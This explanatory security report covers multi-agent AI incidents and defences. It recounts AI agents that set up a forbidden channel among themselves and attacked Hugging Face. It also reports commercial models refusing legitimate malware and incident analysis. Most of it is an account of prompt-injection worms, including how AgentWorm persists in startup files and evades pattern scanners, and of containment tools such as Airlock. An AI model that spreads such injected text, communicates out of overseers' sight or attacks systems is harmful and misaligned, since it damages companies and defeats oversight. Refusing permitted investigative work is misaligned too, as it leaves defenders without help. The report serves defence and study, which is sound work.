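Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's summary of the disclosure, the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the software that processes datasets, stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

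Each company had a different part of the explanation. OpenAI had an alert about agents working together, and Hugging Face had evidence of an automated attack by an unknown operator. Either company's SIEM could correlate only that company's logs. For five days after the disclosure, other companies that read it had good reason to think a criminal group was using an autonomous hacking agent, and might have spent time looking for one.

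Hugging Face later published a detailed reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The attacker spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems. It worked in sandboxes, which are short-lived, isolated environments for running code, and its commands travelled through ordinary public web services.

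That combination defeats several kinds of detection rule. A list of known bad addresses would not include popular web services, and a short-lived sandbox leaves little history to compare with a baseline. Thresholds don't work well either. If all 700 agents together performed the 17,600 actions, each averaged about 25 in four and a half days. A rule that counts actions per agent would have to be far more sensitive than Microsoft's check for Copilot users with over 50 events an hour, while a rule that counts them across all agents would need a way to tell that the agents belonged together.

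Hugging Face's reconstruction describes "an autonomous AI agent" in the singular, driven by a combination of OpenAI models. In the victim's logs, hundreds of cooperating agents may look much like one busy intruder. A team that believes it has removed the intruder may therefore stop looking before the attack is contained.

The investigators grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. Hugging Face therefore used AI to reconstruct the attack, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI had also helped to detect it. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked tasks that involved analysing malware or investigating the incident, so it turned to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

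An investigator's request to explain a piece of malware looks much like an attacker's, so a provider has some reason to refuse it, but the victim gets that refusal while it is dealing with an attack. A security team that plans to use a language model in an investigation should test it beforehand on real malware and attack logs, and arrange special access or a model of its own if the usual one refuses. The team should also keep in mind that the model will read text written by an attacker, since such text misled Pandey and Bhujang's log assistant.

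Investigators were partly lucky to have this evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. A more careful attacker might have deleted those logs or kept none, and 17,600 is only the number of actions that investigators could recover. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the resulting document extremely detailed and noted on 28 July that OpenAI had yet to explain parts of its side.

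### What the clean-ups left in place

| | Binance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign | Malware on a wallet engineer's laptop | Agents exchanging messages through a repository |
| What responders understood | An infected machine | Not the significance of the messages |
| What they removed | The laptop and the credentials | The running agents and the contents of the repository |
| What remained | The hackers' knowledge of the wallet team, and an AI tool that led from one engineer's computer to others | The ability of new agents to set up the same channel |
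| What followed | Theft of about $6.3 billion | An attack on another company |

The two failures call for different remedies. Binance's interpretation of its alert was correct but incomplete. An investigator in June could not have found B's infected computer, because the hackers had not infected it yet. Better analysis of the laptop might have shown what the hackers had learned, but limiting what any one engineer's account could reach through the AI tool would have been more reliable, because it would have helped regardless of which engineer the hackers deceived next.

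At OpenAI, the evidence was already in the repository's messages, and reading them with the right questions in mind might have been enough. More alerts would not have helped, and could have made matters worse by leaving analysts less time for each one.

Prompt injection can combine both problems. An analyst may have to read the text to see why an odd note or unexpected file matters, and ending the session still leaves the hostile email for other agents to read.

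A few clean tests are weak evidence of a repair, and the number of agents at OpenAI makes the problem worse. Suppose that each new agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting up a forbidden channel by itself, independently of the others. Ten restarted agents would probably all behave, but among 700 the chance that at least one sets up a channel is

1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

One agent may be enough, since others can then find the channel and use it. A company that runs agents in such numbers can't rely on unwanted behaviour being rare. It has to remove the permission that makes the behaviour possible, in this case by giving each agent a separate place to write that the others can't read. Agents that are supposed to work together would then need another way to share files, preferably one that records which agent wrote what.

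## How a hostile instruction spreads between agents

OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were not supposed to exchange messages, but many companies connect agents on purpose, so that one reads the mail, another looks up records and a third writes the reply. Each agent then works partly from text that another agent produced, so a hostile instruction in an email can reach agents that never open the email.

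### Channels between agents

The right-hand column of this table is inferred from how the channels work.

| Channel | How text gets from one agent to another | What remains if someone switches off the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Software adds the message to the receiver's prompt | Copies in other agents' prompts and in the chat history |
| Shared memory | One agent saves a note, and another retrieves it for a related task | The note |
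| Shared file | One agent writes a document or settings file, and another reads it later | The file |
| Delegated task | One agent gives another a job, sometimes half finished, with a record of the work so far | The job and its record |

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how a hostile instruction spreads through files in three steps: an agent writes tainted text to a file, software later loads that file into an agent's prompt, and that agent takes a high-risk action.

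Some channels between agents are unplanned. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, most of which run each test in its own container. With one popular tool, mini-SWE-agent, the containers shared a network by default. The researchers started a small service in one container and read fresh data from it in another. Switching off the second container's network closed the route. No model took part in this check, so it shows that a path exists but not that agents would find it.

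### Three agents, each within its permissions

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced the idea of hostile text that copies itself from agent to agent inside one system. Morris II, a related attack from earlier that year, spread by email between different people's AI assistants. In Lee and Tiwari's main example, a user makes an ordinary request and three agents work on it in turn.

| Agent | What it is allowed to do | What it does in the attack |
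|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Open pages and report what they contain | Opens a hostile page and passes on its text |
| Database agent | Look up internal records | Looks up records and adds them to the message |
| Coding agent | Write and run programs | Runs a program that sends the records to the attacker |

Together, the three agents have every part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The web reader reads untrusted content, the database agent has access to private data, and the coding agent can send data out of the system. Someone who reviewed the agents one at a time could approve all three. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

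The correlation rule for agent sessions would miss this theft too, because each agent's session contains only one of the theft's three steps. A company could give every user request a number that all the agents working on it must log, and apply the rule to all entries with the same number. This would work for direct messages and delegated tasks, but not when an agent reads a file left over from an earlier request.

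### What Lee and Tiwari measured

Lee and Tiwari tested chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests that involved an email, a PDF or a web page. They compared self-copying text with a simpler attack that asked the first agent to pass on a single instruction. They also compared agents that saw the whole conversation with agents that saw only part of what earlier agents had written.

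When agents saw only part of the conversation, the simpler attack rarely got beyond two of them, so it could almost never complete a theft that needed three. Self-copying text spread further, though its success rate was about 20 per cent lower than when agents saw everything. But in longer chains where agents saw everything, the simpler attack was slightly better at stealing data than self-copying text, probably because each agent had less to do.

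GPT-3.5 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o, but mostly because it did nothing or made an error. Among the failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9 per cent. Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is safer in a chain of agents.

In a separate simulation, groups of 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in groups of 10 and about 11 turns in groups of 50. It spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

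The spread of a hostile instruction depended on the agents' memory. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. The instruction took over only when its text also manipulated its own rating. Otherwise, other memories displaced it and it died out after three turns.

Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence puts the sending agent's name in front of each message. This lowered the attack success rate by only 5 per cent on its own, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models respond to the style of a text more than to its label. It stopped every attack when combined with a special symbol that marks text from agents. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent succeeded after Lee and Tiwari rewrote the attack text to get around it. They didn't test the combination against automatically generated attacks.

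### A pipeline with and without checks

A company could also inspect what agents pass to each other. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested this on a pipeline of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions and separate prompts. Wang contaminated only the planner, with content such as a false fact or an order to always recommend one programming language. A language model judged whether each agent's output reflected that content.

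With no checks, contamination appeared in the planner's output in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. In at least 35 runs, the final output was contaminated although the planner's had looked clean. In those runs, an investigator who examined only the planner, the agent that received the hostile text, would have missed the contamination.

Wang then repeated the 100 runs with each of two kinds of check at every boundary between agents.

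| | No checks | Comparison with clean reference answers | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output contaminated | 75% | 0% | 4% |
| All four agents contaminated | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one agent contaminated | 78% | 60% | 60% |

The zero is a best case because the reference answers came from before the contamination, and a company would not have such answers for new questions. A more realistic check is to have a separate model review the output without seeing the contaminated prompt. In tests of single agents, this reduced contamination by between 20 and 79 per cent, with a median of 36.5 per cent across eight models. Asking a model to check its own answer within the same prompt was less reliable, and made no difference with GPT-4o-mini.

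In the bottom row, at least one agent was contaminated in 60 per cent of runs, even with checks that kept the final output clean. Incident responders therefore can't assume from a clean report to the user that the agents behind it are clean.

### AgentWorm

In Wang's experiment, the experimenter introduced the contamination, and it moved in one direction. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentWorm* whether an infected agent could infect others by itself and stay infected after a restart. On an isolated network, they ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations.

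OpenClaw loads certain text files into the model's prompt at the start of every session, and by default the agent can edit those files. The attack gets the agent to save the hostile text in one of them. Each later session begins with the attacker's instructions, which include passing the text to other agents in shared chats.

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the text, ran the attacker's command after a restart and passed the text on. They ran 2,250 trials with five models, and 63 per cent succeeded. The rate ranged from 40 per cent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax-M2.5.

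| How the text arrived | Success | Average chain, out of a possible five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Through a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Through an add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| In the chat message itself | 55% | 3.0 |

One message was enough to start an infection, but the 63 per cent figure also includes successes on later attempts. The infected agent could continue the conversation for eight turns and make up to three attempts. On the first attempt, the success rate averaged 46 per cent across the five models.

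The hostile text passed through fewer agents when it travelled in chat messages, because each model reworded it slightly and the instructions became vaguer. Web pages and add-ons delivered exact copies, so a detection signature could match the versions that spread furthest, at least until the attacker changed them. It would be less useful against the reworded versions.

In each of 90 further trials, the hostile text was still in the startup file after five restarts, and no agent had removed it.

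Zhang and colleagues tried several defences with four of the models. Warnings in the agent's own instructions reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65 to 37 per cent at best. OpenClaw's built-in controls varied widely in effectiveness.

| Control | Agent saved the text | Attacker's command ran | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Only a few harmless commands allowed | 75% | 0% | 70% |
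| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands produced what the researchers call "asymptomatic carriers", agents that do no visible damage but still infect others. Endpoint software that looks for suspicious commands would not flag such an agent, and a responder might conclude that the restriction had contained the attack.

The sandbox worked because it ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded the container's files when the session ended. The hostile text never reached the real startup file, so the next session began clean. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Useful changes to those files are presumably lost as well. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox switched on, although public configurations may not be typical of those used in companies.

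The attack also worked on another platform, Hermes Agent, in 57 per cent of 60 trials. Hermes scans new add-ons with more than 65 pattern rules, which blocked the original version of the attack every time but found nothing in the version the researchers reworked.

Zhang and colleagues expect a hostile instruction to spread more slowly in a real company because people might notice strange requests in a chat, and ordinary traffic would compete with the hostile text for the model's attention.

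### The epidemic model

Wu and colleagues borrow the mathematics of infectious disease to estimate when such an infection dies out. Their main concern is agents that go wrong without an attacker and lead others to follow, as may have happened in July, but the equations also apply to injected text. Each agent session is in one of four states:

- susceptible, with nothing hostile in its prompt
- exposed, when it has received the text but not yet acted on it
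- infected, when it acts on the text and can pass it on
- recovered, when it has returned to normal or someone has isolated or reset it.

The model's weights don't change, so one session can be infected while another session of the same model is clean. Recovery doesn't bring immunity.

The reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of new infections that one infected session causes when everyone else is still susceptible. If all agents are alike,

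*R*₀ = *dq*, with *d* = *λ*/*γ*.

Here *λ* is the rate at which an infected session passes text to others, and *γ* is the rate at which infected sessions recover or are cut off, so 1/*γ* is the average time a session stays infectious. Then *d* is the average number of contacts during an infection, and *q* is the chance that a contact leads to a new infection.

Suppose an infected agent contacts four others an hour, each contact has a 30 per cent chance of infecting the receiver, and responders take two hours on average to isolate an infected agent. Then *d* is 4 × 2 = 8 and *R*₀ is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. One case leads on average to 2.4 new cases in the first round of infection, about 6 in the second, 14 in the third and 33 in the fourth.

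To bring *R*₀ down to 1, responders have to isolate each agent within 1/(4 × 0.3) hours, or 50 minutes. They should aim to be faster, since at exactly 1 each case still leads to one more on average. Below 1, the expected total number of cases, including the first, is 1/(1 − *R*₀).

| Average time to isolation | *R*₀ | Expected total number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.4 | No finite figure |
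| 50 minutes | 1 | No finite figure |
| 40 minutes | 0.8 | 5 |
| 25 minutes | 0.5 | 2 |

Halving the number of contacts, or the chance of infection, has the same effect as halving the response time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) concludes from a similar model that a tenfold improvement in an AI model's resistance achieves nothing if the company also gives each agent ten times as many contacts. On a forum that every agent reads, each post reaches the whole group, so with more than ten agents, even the most resistant AI model in that study would be above the threshold.

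When agents differ, a table replaces the single *R*₀. Each entry is the number of agents of one type that an infected agent of the same or another type infects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an illustrative example with two types. Neither type could sustain an infection on its own, but the two together can because each reinfects the other, and the overall figure is 1.092. Testing each type separately would have missed the danger. Isolation and limits on persistence reduce the figure to 0.381.

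### How often agents continue someone else's bad work

Nobody has measured all of these quantities in a working company, but Wu and colleagues measured something close to *q* for delegated tasks. In 20 simulated office and technical scenarios, they gave an agent a record of work left unfinished by another model, which had been altered to refuse less. That model had inspected the situation and prepared a forbidden action. They told the new agent only to continue.

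| Model | Did harm in an ordinary task | Did harm when asked directly | Did harm when continuing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each model attempted each scenario once per condition, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the first and last columns is large, and a company that tested its agents only on ordinary tasks would have seen almost no sign of trouble.

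The prepared action seems to matter most. When DeepSeek received about three quarters of the record, it did harm in none of the 20 scenarios, although it often stalled instead of finishing safely. When it received the complete record, including the prepared action, it did harm in 17. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent taking over a task obtain fresh authorisation for any action that changes something. Ordinary software could enforce this by deleting prepared actions from the record at each handover.

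Wu and colleagues tested only a single handover. They didn't observe an infection that spread by itself or measure whether the agents would have passed the bad plan on.

### Where agents differ from patients

The simple equation assumes that each contact is with a different agent and has an independent chance of success. If an infected agent instead contacts the same four colleagues every hour, it contacts each of them twice in two hours. Each colleague then has a 51 per cent chance of infection, and the expected number of new cases is about 2.0 instead of 2.4.

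Shared models cause a bigger error in the other direction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 12 of the 15 trading systems it examined relied on the same model family, so a text tuned for that family would work about equally well at almost every step. In an extreme case, three texts in ten would infect every agent and the other seven would infect none. The average chance of infection would still be 30 per cent, but a text that had already infected one agent would infect every other agent it reached, so responders would have 15 minutes instead of 50.

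Averages also hide that some agents spread an infection much more than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated spread through agents' memories. Even among agents infected early enough to have had time to spread the infection, 43 per cent infected no others. The 20 per cent that spread it most caused 62 per cent of new infections, and the worst agent infected 19 others directly. It makes sense to isolate the agents with the most readers first, and not to assume an attack is harmless just because the first few infected agents didn't spread it.

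An injected instruction can have no visible effect on an agent at first, but its influence may be permanent. Wang planted a preference in three models, and it was still active after 20 turns of unrelated conversation in all 15 tests. With some other kinds of content, the models behaved normally right after the injection and showed the unwanted behaviour later.

Cleaned agents can also be reinfected. Zhang and colleagues projected their results onto 40,000 agents with five contacts each per round. Even if responders cleaned half of the infected agents each round, between 37 and 58 per cent of all agents would remain infected, depending on the model. With one contact per round and the average success rate, the infection died out. The contact and cleaning rates are assumptions, and the projection treats all agents as equally connected. Still, the projection illustrates why cleaning agents one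 at a time may fail while the agents can still reach each other.

When several agents are infected, one may have infected the others, or they may all have read the same hostile email. Investigators can't tell which happened just from logs of what each agent sent. They also need to know what each agent read, and when.

The largest difference is that an agent's writing can keep infecting other agents after responders isolate the agent that wrote it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory makes it much harder to return a group of agents to an earlier state. In the worked example, suppose the infected agent spreads its text through a shared file, and four new agents read the file each hour. Responders isolate the agent after 50 minutes but leave the file in place. By then the file has caused one new infection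 on average. After two hours it will have caused 2.4, the same as if nobody had isolated the agent.

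## Airlock, a way to isolate one agent while the others keep working

By the time an analyst learns that an agent has followed an attacker's instructions, other agents may have read its output. If the analyst switches off only the first agent, those others will keep running with the attacker's text in their prompts. Switching off every agent would prevent this, but it would also stop work unrelated to the attack.

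*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from November 2026 that tries to avoid this choice. Airlock records which agent read what. After an alert, it uses the record to find the agents that the bad text has reached and leaves the others running.

### What the existing controls can stop

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts a suspicious agent's connections instead of switching it off. After each round of conversation, the software draws a graph with a node for each agent and a link for each message. A neural network uses what each agent and its neighbours wrote to estimate the probability that the agent is compromised. In the next round, the software removes all outgoing links from the agents it flags.

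Wang and colleagues trained the network on groups of eight agents and used it on larger groups without retraining. In a group of 65 agents, 51 per cent were giving wrong or harmful output after three rounds without G-Safeguard, compared with 12 per cent with it. But when the attack came through a tool and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents went wrong with G-Safeguard than without it in all four of the network layouts tested. Many of the tests also had some agents argue for wrong answers to quiz questions, which is very different from data theft.

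The larger problem is that, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Cutting the attacker's outgoing links does nothing about what those agents have read.

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent give a task to an agent that another team or company runs. The first agent can ask to cancel the task. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server tries to comply, but "success is not guaranteed". According to Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for this command, if the agent supports cancelling, the caller should expect no more updates about the task after the request. The lack of updates does not confirm that the work has stopped.

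Cancelling also comes too late if the task has finished. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the request then returns an error. The agents that received the task's result keep working, and the caller can't easily find them because A2A hides each agent's tools, memory and plans from the others.

LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, instead saves checkpoints as the agents work, so a developer can return to one from before the attack. LangChain's *use time travel* explains that every step after the checkpoint then runs again, including calls to models and outside services, and may give different results. An email that an agent sent after the checkpoint stays sent, and the agent may send it again.

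Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in seven agent frameworks and protocols, including these two, and found none that identifies which agents used a faulty output.

### How Airlock records who read what

Airlock works with a runtime, the software that starts agents and carries their messages and actions. Each computer that hosts agents also runs a supervising program. The agents have no passwords of their own for email or devices. They send each request to the supervisor, which checks permissions, records the request and carries it out.

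Permissions narrow each time one agent gives a task to another. The new task can have only those permissions that the receiving agent and the task that created it both have:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(receiving agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

Suppose a records agent is allowed to read every customer's prices, and a mail agent is working on a task that covers only one customer. If the mail agent asks the records agent for help, the records agent can read only that customer's prices while handling the request. Similarly, an agent that isn't allowed to send email can't get around the restriction by asking another agent to send it.

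This would probably have been less effective against Lee and Tiwari's three-agent theft, in which each agent stayed within its permissions. If one coordinator with broad permissions assigns all three tasks, each task can still receive everything it needs.

Each supervisor keeps a journal of the tasks it starts, the data they read and write, and the actions they take. A central coordinator combines the journals into a provenance graph, which links each piece of data to the tasks that read it. The graph also links successive turns of a conversation, since an agent may remember the earlier ones. It identifies data by a hash of its contents, so an edited file counts as a new version. If an agent doesn't declare which inputs it used, the supervisor on its computer assumes the agent used everything it received.

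Information-flow control inside a single agent, as in FIDES, checks labels before each action and can block ordinary work at any time. Airlock mostly lets agents work normally until there is an alert, and only then uses the graph to decide what to stop.

### The taint rule, with five agents

In Airlock, a task is tainted if the alert names it, or if it used something from a tainted task after that task had become tainted. Let *X*₀ be the set of items that the alert names, *T*(*u*) the time when *u* became tainted, and *r*(*u*, *v*) the time when *v* read from *u*. Then

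*v* is tainted if *v* ∈ *X*₀, or if some tainted *u* has *T*(*u*) ≤ *r*(*u*, *v*).

The coordinator applies the rule repeatedly, because each newly tainted task may have readers of its own.

Suppose a wholesaler has five agents. The mail agent summarises incoming orders in a shared file. At 10:02 it reads an email with a request to send customers' discount terms to an outside address, and it writes the request into a new version of the summary. The alert comes at 10:08.

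| Agent | What it read | Time | Is it tainted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | The hostile email | 10:02 | Yes, because the alert names it |
| Records agent | The mail agent's new summary | 10:04 | Yes, because 10:02 is before 10:04 |
| Reply agent | The records agent's list of discounts | 10:06 | Yes, because 10:04 is before 10:06 |
| Report agent | The same list of discounts | 10:07 | Yes, because 10:04 is before 10:07 |
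| Stock agent | The mail agent's previous summary | 10:00 | No, because 10:02 is after 10:00 |

The stock agent can keep ordering goods from suppliers because it read an earlier version of the mail agent's work. A rule that ignored time would have stopped it too.

The comparison depends on reasonably accurate clocks. If the clock on the stock agent's computer were three minutes slow, a reading at 10:03 would appear in the journal as 10:00.

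### Full quarantine and the cheapest cut

Airlock can respond in two ways. In a full quarantine, it pauses all tainted tasks, removes their permission to act on the outside world, and holds everything they have written or scheduled. The wholesaler would lose the use of four agents, but the stock agent would keep working. The new summary would also be held, so the stock agent couldn't read it later and become tainted.

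That can stop more than necessary. Suppose the reply agent also answers questions from staff, which is harmless as long as it can't email outsiders. Airlock instead finds the least disruptive set of commands that blocks every harmful action while letting tainted agents do other things.

The administrator first chooses the protected actions, which a tainted agent must never carry out. Airlock then builds a second graph, which shows the work in progress and what could happen next. A starting point *s* leads to everything tainted, and every protected action leads to an end point *t*. Any path from *s* to *t* is a way for the attacker's text to do harm.

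Each containment command *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), which estimates the healthy work it would stop, and removes certain links from the graph. Airlock looks for the set of commands *C* with the lowest total cost

Σ *c*(*a*), summed over every *a* in *C*,

that leaves no path from *s* to *t*. This is called a minimum cut.

At the wholesaler, three paths remain at 10:08. The reply agent could email the discounts to the outsider (path 1), the report agent could upload them to the accountant's website (path 2), and the stock agent could read the new summary at 10:30 and then place a false order (path 3). The costs in this table are invented.

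| Command | Cost | Paths it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the mail agent and the records agent | 3 | None |
| Stop the reply agent from emailing outsiders | 2 | 1 |
| Pause the reply agent | 6 | 1 |
| Hold the report agent's upload | 1 | 2 |
| Hold the new summary | 1 | 3 |
| Stop the stock agent from ordering | 5 | 3 |
| Block outside actions by every agent | 12 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The cut with the lowest total weight, 4, stops the reply agent's outside email and holds the upload and the summary. Pausing the two agents where the problem began blocks nothing, because their output has already gone to other agents.

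A command is useful only if it arrives in time. Let *R*(*a*) be the links that command *a* removes and *d*(*e*) the earliest time at which something could happen over link *e*. Airlock gives the command credit only for

*R̂*(*a*) = { *e* ∈ *R*(*a*) : *t*ₙₒ𝓌 + *β* + *L* < *d*(*e*) },

where *t*ₙₒ𝓌 is the current time, *β* is an allowance for planning and *L* is the time a command needs to take effect. The defaults are 0.05 seconds for *β* and 0.4 for *L*. If the reply agent could send its email in two seconds, a command that needs 0.45 seconds would count. But suppose commands took four seconds to reach that agent's computer. Neither of the commands aimed at the reply agent would count, and the company would have to block all outside actions at its mail server and web gateway. The lowest cost would rise from 4 to 12.

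Finding the least disruptive set of commands can be very slow when commands overlap in complicated ways. Airlock's commands usually nest. For example, pausing an agent also does everything that removing its email permission would do. Zhan and colleagues prove that for nested commands, a single run of a standard network calculation called maximum flow finds the exact answer. In their tests, this took about 0.03 milliseconds.

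The coordinator receives the journals with a delay, so its graph may be slightly out of date when it chooses a cut. As a precaution, it sends out the cut and also holds new messages from any agent that tainted text could still reach, adding wider holds if time is short. Each supervisor confirms the command and reports its current position in its journal. Once the coordinator has read every journal up to the reported position and found no path left for tainted text, it declares the incident contained and releases the holds it no longer needs.

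### The smart-home test

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a service that controls home devices. A planning agent writes a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads and remembers the schedule and answers users, and for about 30 per cent of requests it also switches a desk lamp. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. Scripted programs played the agents so that every form of containment could be tested on the same events.

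The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule. In some runs the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, and in others it came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. The table gives averages over five runs for what happened after the late alert.

| Containment | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
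| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| G-Safeguard | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output achieved nothing, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Both versions of Airlock stopped the lamp commands and left the automation agent alone. But stopping the faulty agent's team did the same, because in this small service the team boundary happened to match the spread of the bad data.

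The minimum cut let almost all the tainted answers through by design, because the researchers had classed device commands as protected and answers as unprotected. That setting would not stop a data leak like the one in the supplier's email example, where the reply itself disclosed competitors' prices. A company that used Airlock against leaks would have to protect every reply to an outsider and any reply that a browser might display with an image from another server, as in EchoLeak.

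Airlock also cannot undo actions already taken. In the runs without containment, seven tainted lamp commands had typically gone through before the late alert. The next came 7.6 seconds after the alert, which left plenty of time to act.

When the alert came early, the simplest method, rejecting the schedule before any agent read it, did best and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock averaged nine correct answers because each stopped agents from reading the schedule in only one of five runs.

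Freezing queued actions can stop a scheduled email, but it would have done little here. When the alert came, only one of the 76 harmful actions that containment could still have prevented was already queued. The other 75 would have come from work the agents had not yet done.

In a second test, agents running on real language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby, using a shared calendar in which the researchers had altered a booking. The models accepted the false booking in every run that included it. Without containment, agents running on the model Qwen carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert, such as setting lamps and posting announcements, and the other single-model set-ups carried out 75. With Airlock, agents carried out no wrong actions after the alert in any of the six set-ups.

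When the false booking reached the planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the minimum cut kept running the assistant, which answered five of the six correctly. The researchers checked 1,870 changes in the lamps' physical state against the journals and found an authorised command for each. None of the 704 commands on hold had reached a lamp.

### Healthy work, delays and a failure at 63 agents

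In all, Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on their test network, 161 with language models in the meeting rooms, and 24,266 simulations. The next table combines two comparisons from the test network. A run is "clean" if no tainted task carried out a protected action after the alert. "Healthy work kept" is the median share of unaffected but threatened work that finished without anyone having to repeat it.

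| Containment | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| G-Safeguard | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop all later tasks in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
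| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Airlock was also clean in all 42 runs of the comparison with A2A. LangGraph's checkpoints let nearly all the healthy work finish eventually, but the agents repeated 111 tasks and 25 outside actions. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team, which had worked well in the home, failed in most of these runs because data had crossed between teams.

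Airlock's benefit seems to come more from the provenance graph than from the mathematics of the cut. A simpler version that held only tainted files and actions, without pausing any agent, was also clean in all 54 runs and kept 94 per cent of the healthy work. Over 48 matched runs, the minimum cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, but that difference could easily be chance, and the cut needed about twice as many control messages.

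The minimum cut had a larger advantage over full quarantine when contamination spread fast. In ten runs in which tainted agents constantly started new tasks and took actions nobody had asked for, full quarantine preserved 54 per cent of the healthy work, while the minimum cut preserved all of it.

Airlock's estimates of how much work a cut will lose are crude. Across the main tests, they had a correlation of only 0.13 with the work each run actually lost. A poor estimate can waste work but doesn't make the cut less safe, because every cut the software considers has to block all the paths. Zhan and colleagues found that estimates based on an agent's expected future work would have raised the correlation to 0.7.

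Airlock typically confirmed containment 0.18 seconds after the alert, and within 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten. At the busiest site, one in a hundred commands took 2.3 seconds or more to confirm, much longer than the 0.4 seconds the software was designed for.

To test whether the deadline formula mattered, the researchers added delays. With four extra seconds of delay, containment took 6.2 seconds, but no tainted action got through. A version that ignored deadlines let one tainted action through in one of 12 runs. The formula may therefore help, though one run is weak evidence.

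The system failed on a larger group of 63 agents. The coordinator couldn't read the journals fast enough and fell 50 to 90 seconds behind in the largest set-up. Only 1 of 22 runs was clean, and 79 tainted actions went through. Airlock still detected that its information was incomplete, and it never marked these incidents as contained. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three computers, while OpenAI's incident in July involved hundreds of agents.

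Recording everything also takes time. Each handover between agents took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The agents spent far longer on their work, so whole jobs took between 8.5 per cent less and 8.5 per cent more time than with A2A.

### Alerts, attackers and actions outside the runtime

All of these comparisons begin with a correct alert, because the researchers knew which output was wrong and their software flagged it at a set time. A real security team would first have to notice the attack. Airlock's own detectors look for agents that exceed their permissions or run for too long, and they caught 35 of 36 such faults, usually within a fifth of a second. Airlock does little to help with the kind of attack described at the start, in which an agent sends a price list using permissions it already has and doesn't run for too long.

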